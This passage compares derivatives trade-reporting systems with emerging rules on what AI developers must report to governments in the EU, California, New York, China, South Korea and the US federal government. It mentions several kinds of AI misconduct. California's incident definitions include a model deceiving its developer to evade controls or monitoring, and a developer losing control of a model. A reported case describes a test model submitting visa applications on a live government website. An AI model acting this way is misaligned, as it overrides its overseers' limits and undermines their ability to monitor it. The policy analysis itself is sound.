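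That is a good reason to move the collateral figures to a separate report, as the EU has done, but a weak reason to stop collecting them. The one field the associations would keep shows what kind of collateral arrangement the parties have. With that field alone, a regulator in August 2008 could have learned that AIG's contracts called for collateral, but not how much AIG had posted. Even the present 15 fields, which record the amounts that have changed hands, would have left out an important clause that lets the buyer demand more collateral after a downgrade.

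ISDA and SIFMA also point out that swap dealers already send monthly risk reports to the National Futures Association, an industry body with regulatory duties. These reports include each dealer's fifteen largest exposures to other parties. AIG might well have appeared on several dealers' lists in 2008, but monthly reports would have been too infrequent to track AIG's last weeks, when its estimated cash needs changed daily.

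Bank A's file goes to a repository, where software checks it. In the EU, firms use a standard message format called ISO 20022 XML, so a computer can find each item in the same place in every file. The software looks for missing fields, entries the rules don't allow, and combinations that make no sense. For example, it would reject a swap that ends before it starts. But it would probably accept a report for $20 million from a bank that had actually sold $10 million of protection, because a swap can be that large.

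For the swaps it oversees, the CFTC requires dealers to check their data on open contracts every 30 days. A dealer that finds an error has seven business days to correct it, and must notify the CFTC if it can't meet that deadline. Since July 2025, CFTC staff have not insisted on this notice when the error affects no more than 5 percent of the dealer's open swaps of that type. A client that notices an error has three business days to tell the dealer.

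The CFTC calls the first report on Monday's deal creation data and the reports that follow continuation data. Suppose that after a year the price of protection on Corporation X has risen to 300 basis points. The fund is paying $100,000 a year less than a new buyer would, and has four years left, so its contract is worth somewhat less than $400,000 after allowing for interest and the chance that X defaults early. Bank A has lost the same amount, and its updated valuations show the loss as it grows.

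Bank A also has to report changes to the contract. If the fund transfers half of its protection to another fund, the repository's record has to show the new party. In 2005, dealers themselves sometimes took months to find out about such transfers.

If the parties decide to clear the swap, the clearing house reports the two contracts that replace it. The CFTC rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the clearing house's report on the original swap to include the codes of all three contracts. Without this link, a regulator could mistake $10 million of protection for $30 million. The linking doesn't always work, and ISDA and SIFMA complain of "orphaned" original swaps that still appear to be open after clearing.

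If Corporation X never defaults, the swap expires after five years and drops out of the list of open contracts. An EU repository must keep the record for at least ten more years.

### What regulators and the public receive

ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) describes several reports that EU repositories produce for the authorities from the incoming files. The trade activity report lists every event in the life of each contract. The trade state report shows all contracts open at the end of the day, with their latest terms. Similar reports cover margin, and others list rejected files and trades on which the two parties disagree.

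To find the overextended seller with five buyers, an official would start with the trade state report, search it for the seller's code and the borrower, and add up the amounts. The total would be $50 billion of protection only if the official were allowed to open the records of all five contracts.

The public gets much less information. In the United States, repositories publish the price and size of individual trades but withhold the names of the parties. Bank A's swap would appear within 24 hours as a CDS on Corporation X at 200 basis points, with a size of "$5MM+". For CDS on a single borrower, the published size is capped at $5 million, so a $10 million trade looks the same as a $500 million one. Trades that the CFTC regulates generally appear in real time, but the rules allow a delay for very large ones and cap the sizes shown.

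Congress asked for some of this secrecy. The CFTC (2020) explains in its rule on public reporting that the law requires it to protect the parties' identities and to consider whether publication would "materially reduce market liquidity". Bank A may want to pass on its risk to another dealer, as Natixis did in Stulz's example. If other dealers knew that Bank A had just sold a huge amount, they could raise their prices before it asked for a quote. Bank A would expect this and charge the fund more to begin with.

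EMIR repositories publish only totals. A separate EU law, MiFIR, governs the publication of individual trades, and ESMA used the repositories' data to work out how MiFIR should apply to CDS. ESMA found that trading was concentrated in five-year contracts and in the newest versions of the main European indices, while most other contracts were rarely traded. It used these findings to set size thresholds and publication delays.

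Buyers can use the published data to check whether they paid a fair price, but it doesn't show how much protection a particular firm has sold. So the overselling problem that Acharya and Bisin described remains, and only regulators have the information to deal with it.

### Codes for firms, trades and products

To add up one seller's contracts, a computer has to match the seller's identity across reports. Large financial groups have hundreds of subsidiaries with similar names, and clerks abbreviate them differently. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. The CFTC began with an interim code, which DTCC and SWIFT, the bank messaging network, ran jointly. In March 2014 O'Malia reported that regulators had made good progress toward a global version.

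The unique transaction identifier (UTI) identifies a single contract. If a bank in New York trades with a bank in Paris, the swap may appear in both an American and a European repository, and anyone who combines the two needs to know that it is the same swap. In 2014 the CFTC had its own code for this, but there was no international standard, and ISDA had proposed a slightly different version. American reports switched to the UTI with the 2022 rewrite. Japan, Hong Kong and Australia have also made it compulsory, according to Futures & Options World's *Regulatory Reforms & Impact on Trade Repository Usage* (2026).

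The unique product identifier (UPI) took longest. It shows what kind of contract the parties have traded and what the contract refers to, so that a regulator can find all the CDS on Corporation X without reading each firm's own description. A CFTC working group on product codes first met in March 2014. International guidance followed in 2017 and a formal standard in 2021. American firms had to use the UPI from January 29, 2024, thirteen and a half years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The requirement first applied to interest rate, currency, credit and equity swaps, while commodity swaps were left for later.

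The codes probably arrived in this order because each required more agreement than the one before. A company already exists legally and is usually listed in a public register, so a company code needs little more than an office to issue it. The two parties to a trade need a rule about which of them creates its code. For a product code, the whole industry has to agree on which differences between contracts matter.

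### One report or two

If Bank A and the fund were both in the EU, both would have to report the swap by the end of Tuesday, possibly to different repositories. The repositories would pair the two reports by their UTI and then compare them field by field. If Bank A had entered $20 million and the fund $10 million, the repositories would find the discrepancy. In the American system, only Bank A reports the swap, so the repository has no second report to compare.

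In ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), a review of how to simplify reporting, firms named two-sided reporting as one of their three largest costs. Most of the money goes to finding out why the two reports disagree and correcting them, rather than to sending the second report.

ESMA nonetheless rejected a complete move to one-sided reporting. Independent reports from both sides of a trade help authorities find errors and missing trades, and follow risk as it passes from one dealer to the next.

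But ESMA does want fewer second reports. When a bank trades with a small non-financial company, the bank is already legally responsible for reporting for both. ESMA would extend this to all non-financial companies that trade with financial firms. Non-financial companies make up about 55 percent of the firms that must report but account for less than 10 percent of trades, so the change would help many firms while affecting a small part of the market. For those trades, though, the EU would in effect have one-sided reporting, because both reports would come from the same bank and comparing them would show only whether they were consistent. ESMA accepts this and would drop the comparison where one party reports for both. It has not decided who should report trades between two financial firms, which make up most of the market's trades.

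EU law also requires the parties to a derivative to compare their portfolios with each other outside the repositories, and ESMA would keep this rule. The CFTC has a similar rule for swap dealers. ISDA and SIFMA want the CFTC to abolish its rule because they say it duplicates the 30-day check. They also want the CFTC to end the client's duty to point out errors.

The two checks catch different mistakes. In the 30-day check, a dealer compares the repository's data with its own books, so the check can't reveal a mistake in the books. If the CFTC agreed to both requests, the client's main chance to catch such a mistake would be the confirmation at the start of the trade. That might be enough for a simple swap that never changes, but it would be a poor safeguard for a contract that the parties amend several times over five years.

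### The size of the system

In 2025, ESMA counted 13.8 billion lifecycle events for derivatives reported under EMIR by 184,000 counterparties. On average, 35.6 million positions were open, and about 53 million new or updated records arrived each day, or about 1.5 per open position. Many of these were probably routine updates such as valuations. At that rate, the EU's repositories receive as many records in about four minutes as the big dealers had unconfirmed trades in their 2005 backlog.

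ESMA estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on reporting under EMIR, MiFIR and a third law, on securities lending. The range is wide because ESMA had to extrapolate from a small survey and tried three methods. ESMA believes that merging the three systems, so that firms report each trade only once, would save 22 to 24 percent of the annual cost.

The authorities spend far less. Eighteen national regulators and the EU's central banking and systemic risk bodies told ESMA that their work on the same three sets of data costs them about €19 million a year in total. The full figure must be higher, because some national regulators did not take part. Even on the lowest estimate of the firms' costs, the industry spends about 55 times as much supplying the data as these authorities spend collecting and using it.

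## What AI developers must report and to whom

The first American attempt to collect regular reports on AI training runs lasted less than fifteen months. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or planned to develop, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, and who held the finished model's weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

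The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. In January 2024 the administration was ready to start collecting the test results (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed the regulation that a permanent reporting system needed. Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it had carried out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the run, the security of the model weights and the red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies would have to report.

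This proposal was the closest any American authority has come to a repository for training runs. The bureau never finalized the rule, and on January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order on which it was based. Swap reporting was harder to undo because Congress had required it in the Dodd-Frank Act, which a president cannot revoke.

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act has the most extensive reporting duties now in force. They apply to providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as having it.

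Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, a provider can know this before training ends because it allocates computing power in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider should therefore estimate the total computing power before it starts a large run, and notify the Commission then if the estimate meets the threshold.

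The notification needs to show only that the model meets the threshold. When it notifies the Commission, a provider can also argue that its model is unusual and poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets.

Most of the detail goes into technical documentation, which Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up to date. It covers the model's design and number of parameters, training data and methods, compute, training time and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also include evaluation results and a description of its adversarial testing. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk. The provider hands over the documentation only when a national authority or the AI Office,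 the Commission's unit for these models, asks for it. The documentation is therefore more like the records a bank must keep for its examiners than the derivatives data it sends to a trade repository every day.

Article 55 adds a duty to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

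- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't set deadlines in days for these reports, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

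A signatory also writes a Model Report before release, describing the model, the risks the company considered, the tests it ran, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory must normally send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months.

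A company that refuses to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Meta did in July 2025, must still obey the AI Act and show by some other means that it does.

The Commission has had full enforcement powers over these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also penalize providers for incorrect answers to its requests for information. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply.

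The EU AI Act's reporting rules are weakest for models used internally. According to the Act's preamble, a company does not place a model on the market if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses a model only for its own research can therefore argue that it does not have to report anything to the Commission.

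### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

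All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
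- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

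A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the section on incident reports reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The official form has to include only the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to, whereas a swap dealer must correct errors in its reports.

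The four items are enough to alert an official that something has gone wrong. They would not let anyone add up incidents or compare developers, because each company writes its statement in its own words and the form has no required field for the model's name, its compute or the number of people affected.

Members of the public can report incidents on the same form as developers. Officials must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

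Large frontier developers have a further duty that directly covers internal deployment. They must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Cal OES quotes this rule on *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page through which companies submit their reports.

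The words "any assessment" make the report depend on what the company has decided to examine. Another part of the law limits this freedom by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. The state can penalize a company for ignoring its framework. Even so, the state receives the developer's opinion of the risk, which can be reassuring even when the risk is high, as AIG's would have been in early 2007. It does not receive a list of the models in use or the permissions they have.

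The law separately requires a developer to publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Because these reports are public, the state learns of the release at the same time as everyone else.

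Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about the incidents. Trade repositories are based on roughly the same compromise, but there are so few AI developers that it may be easy to guess whose incident a total describes.

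The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under this law for failing to do so. The EU's maximum fine for a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion would be €600 million.

SB 53 also lets developers opt to follow a federal incident-reporting standard designated by California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least about as strict as California's, even if reports under it do not go to California. A developer that opts in and then fails to comply violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on the developers that choose it.

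### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the governor's announcement, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California's law ordinarily allows 15 days.

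The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will publish reports every year. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares nine sets of AI rules and proposals, including these laws. It finds that they agree on the basic duties of writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing and reducing risks. Most of the nine also protect whistleblowers, but RAISE does not, so New York lacks one of the ways California might learn about an incident that a company had kept quiet.

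Illinois had approved a similar law, SB 315, by June 2026. Unlike SB 53 and RAISE, it requires frontier developers to have an outside party evaluate their models. Drafts of both those laws included this requirement, but legislators removed it. The final version of SB 53 requires a developer to disclose only whether it used an outside evaluator. If the Illinois rule works, it will produce a second description of a model to compare with the developer's own.

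### China and South Korea

China bases its reporting rules on the service rather than the training run. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Companies report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. A filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and the provider's own assessment of the algorithm. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can suspend the service.

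Chinese officials thus know about public chatbots before most users do. But the 2023 measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model used only internally is exempt, however powerful it is.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires some developers to submit the results of their safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The requirement applies to developers whose systems meet criteria that include more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The ministry can order a company to correct a failure, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the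 first year.

### The federal government in 2026

The United States still had no federal law on frontier AI reporting in December 2026. It had an executive order, a set of testing agreements, a pledge signed by six companies, and a demand from a White House task force.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, is the most precise of these. The order, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency decides this with a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so coverage depends on capability rather than training compute. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before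 releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end at the release to partners, which may come before the public release. The order does not require reports of incidents or internal use. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The details of the framework are secret. In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. Outsiders cannot find out what a developer under this framework gives the government apart from access to the model, whereas anyone can look up the fields of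 a swap report.

The government also has stronger powers than the June order suggests. CSIS reports that on June 12, ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary framework would have had that directive in mind.

CSIS notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, these agreements allow the center to test models both before and after public release. Companies may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed so that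 testers can measure what the model can do.

This access lets the center make its own measurements instead of relying on the company's description. But such an agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it, and it covers the models the company brings to the center. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

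On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, keep the models from hacking into other systems, submit to independent assessment, and have a committee of the board review internal reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the promises Duball describes requires a company to send anything to the government.

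### Whether the October demand is binding

On October 9, a White House task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." Trump had just created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chairman. The task force issued the statement after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

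Curi and colleagues describe this as a mandate and a break with an approach that had been voluntary, at least in name. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert power over the companies. But according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on October 15.

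Both accounts can be accurate, because a government can demand something without making it a legal duty. The statement cites no statute and creates no offense of failing to report. It doesn't define an incident, name an office to receive reports, set a deadline more exact than "immediately", or specify a penalty. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, probably the September accord, which also has no enforcement mechanism.

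At the October 15 meeting, the task force gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system that would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). The task force had therefore demanded reports before it had a process for receiving them. The next day, three federal agencies published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

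In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). In that account, the relief is for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, instead presents it as an offer to AI developers and a retreat from the October warning. It also says Michael was still working with the companies on standard reporting protocols. The first version is narrower and closer to the task force's evident concern with cyberdefense, but reporting is voluntary in both.

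The October demand is therefore best understood as political pressure. The largest companies have strong reasons to heed it, because they sell to the government and the June directive showed how quickly the government can restrict a model. A small developer with no federal contracts has less to fear. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the task force must complete its own report on AI risks within 120 days, and that report may lead to firmer requirements in early 2027.

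### One model from plan to release

Suppose that in January 2027 a large American developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The run starts on March 1 and takes 100 days. Staff start using the finished model in mid-June, and the company releases it worldwide on October 1.

The European Commission should hear of it first. The company knows in January that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations and intends to sell it in Europe, so the notice is due within two weeks. Even if the company waited until the model actually crossed the threshold, that would happen early in the run:

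100 days × 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10²⁶) ≈ 3.3 days

The developer would have two more weeks to notify the Commission, which would therefore know by about the eighteenth day. Under the abandoned American rule, the Commerce Department would have received a notice in mid-April, when the run was nearly half finished.

California receives no notice of the run. It may learn of the model in the summer, when the company sends its next summary of risks from internal use, but only if the company has assessed those risks and mentions this model. New York receives no advance notice either. If something goes badly wrong during training, both states' incident rules could apply before the run ends, because SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts to train a large enough model, and RAISE has a similar structure.

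US officials might see the model before October if the company volunteers it for testing. Chinese regulators require a filing only if the company offers a service to the public in China. South Korea expects the company to report the results of its risk management once the law covers the model, but does not require a separate notice when a training run starts.

The table below compares the duties and promises. It leaves out Illinois, whose main addition to the California approach is the outside evaluation.

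| Regime | What the government receives, and when | Recipient | Covers a run before it ends? | Covers deployments? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 (revoked in 2025) | Quarterly notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations; answers to questions within 30 days | Commerce Department | Yes, up to six months ahead | Not directly | Never settled in a final rule |
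| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice within two weeks; documents on request; Model Report at release; incidents in 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission's AI Office | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | Release in the EU; purely internal use largely exempt | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; internal-use risk summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in emergencies | Only if an incident occurs | Internal use through summaries; release through a public report | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
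| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incidents in 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Only if an incident occurs | Through published safety documents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's filing system | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | No | Public services only | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management for models above 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | No separate notice | As part of risk management | 30 million won |
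| US order of June 2026 | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release to partners | Federal agencies, including the NSA | If the developer asks for a decision early | Planned releases, voluntarily | None |
| CAISI testing agreements | Access to models for testing | Commerce Department | Not as a duty | Before and after release, by agreement | None announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No regular report | The companies' own boards | No | Through internal controls | None |
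| Super Intelligence Force demand, October 2026 | Incidents "immediately" | The task force; reporting process still in development | Only if an incident occurs | Only if an incident occurs | None stated |

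## What triggers a report and what escapes it

Firms have to report every swap, whatever its size, and report again whenever the contract changes. American rules also require a firm to register as a swap dealer once its dealing passes $8 billion of notional amount in a year. In reporting, registration only determines which party sends the report, so a swap between two unregistered firms still has to be reported to a repository.

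An AI developer reports when a model crosses a threshold or when something goes wrong. A very capable model can fall below the threshold and require no notice, and a model above it can change substantially before the next report. California's large developers, for example, send their internal-use summaries on a schedule, and the law doesn't list changes that would require one sooner. Firms know when they have signed a derivatives contract, but someone has to notice an AI incident and decide that it fits the legal definition, so incidents are a less certain trigger.

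### Swaps that escape

Even with so broad a trigger, regulators miss some of the risk, because banks can put a trade beyond one regulator's reach by booking it abroad. American rules broadly cover a swap if one party is American, has an American guarantor, or is registered as a dealer in the United States. In 2013 and 2014 several large American banks stopped guaranteeing the swaps of some London affiliates, so trades between those affiliates and other foreign firms fell outside much of the American regime. The EU's rules cover an EU bank's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries.

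Such trades usually reach a repository somewhere, so the gap matters most to the parent's home supervisor. The parent may end up paying even without a guarantee, as Citigroup did in December 2007 when it took on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had no legal duty to rescue. AIG had guaranteed the swaps of its Financial Products subsidiary, so today's American rules would probably have covered them even though the business was in London.

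Customized contracts go to a repository, but the standard fields may describe them badly. Suppose a bank sells two contracts on the same 40 companies with the same notional amount. One pays out when the first company defaults and the other only when the fifth does. The first is far riskier for the bank, but the two would look alike in a report that left out this term. American reports have a field that flags swaps whose unusual terms affect their price. An official who sees the flag knows to ask for the contract but can't calculate anything from the flag itself.

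The third gap is the definition of a swap. If Corporation X defaults, an investor who owns its bonds loses as much as a bank that has sold the same amount of protection on them, but only the bank has a swap to report. A regulated insurer can promise nearly the same payout in a financial guarantee policy, which American regulators left out of the definition in 2012. A fund that wants to bet on a share with borrowed money can take a loan and buy the share, or it can sign a total return swap, in which a bank pays it the share's gains and collects the losses and a fee. Only the swap is reportable. (The investment firm Archegos used such swaps before it collapsed in 2021.)

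Firms can also change a contract's legal category while keeping the risk. In October 2012, just as the American definition of a swap took effect, the exchange operator ICE converted its cleared energy swaps into futures. The positions no longer appeared in swap reports, though regulators could still see them through other data on futures. A swap repository also omits losses from other sources, so even a perfect one in 2008 would not have shown AIG's losses on its own investments.

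### A model between two thresholds

AI developers can estimate training compute from the design of a model, using a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token in training. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

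For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American 10²⁶. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe. California's law would not treat it as a frontier model unless the developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI development, estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ from its parameters and data.

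In some models each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds, though it would be two and a half times as large as the first model.

The approximation covers only the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that industry observers thought this further training took 10 to 20 percent of total training compute by mid-2025. A developer that uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main stage is under the American threshold if only that stage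 counts. If later training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold. California explicitly counts fine-tuning, which avoids a dispute over whether to include it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a law must also settle whether to count the work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count the compute that another model used to write the training data. They warn that two states could adopt the same number and still disagree about which models it covers. The type of arithmetic can also matter. California counts "integer or floating-point" operations, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises the EU to say simply "operations".

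### How many models cross

According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU in July 2024 that had been officially reported as above 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be at or above that level, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

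Most of these numbers are estimates because developers have published so little. When Epoch has to infer compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ could easily be below the EU threshold. Outsiders can identify the obvious cases, but near the threshold officials depend on the developer's count.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its low and high scenarios, and 235 by 2030, with a range from 61 to 528. These totals leave out models that companies never reveal, and they count a model and its later variants once. By 2030, most of the models above the threshold would be well behind the frontier. In the middle scenario, only 11 of the models released that year would use more than a tenth of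 the compute of the year's largest run.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objects that lawmakers set a threshold meant to cover a handful of systems, and that it will soon cover a couple of hundred. It calls the result a "compliance tax" on models that pose no catastrophic risk. The size of the burden depends on what a company must do once a model crosses the threshold. If it only has to file a short notice, two hundred of them would cost companies little and would be a tiny workload compared with what EU trade repositories receive every day. Full audits would be a real burden, and regulators would probably lack the staff to read two hundred of them.

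### What a compute threshold misses

Training methods improve, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. If the compute needed halves annually, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A law with a fixed compute threshold would then cover the old model but not a new one with the same abilities.

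A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model inherits much of the large model's behavior for a fraction of the compute, and under most laws, only the small model's own training counts. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision when the state adopted California's definition. The change made it easier to comply with both laws but reopened a gap that New York's legislators had closed.

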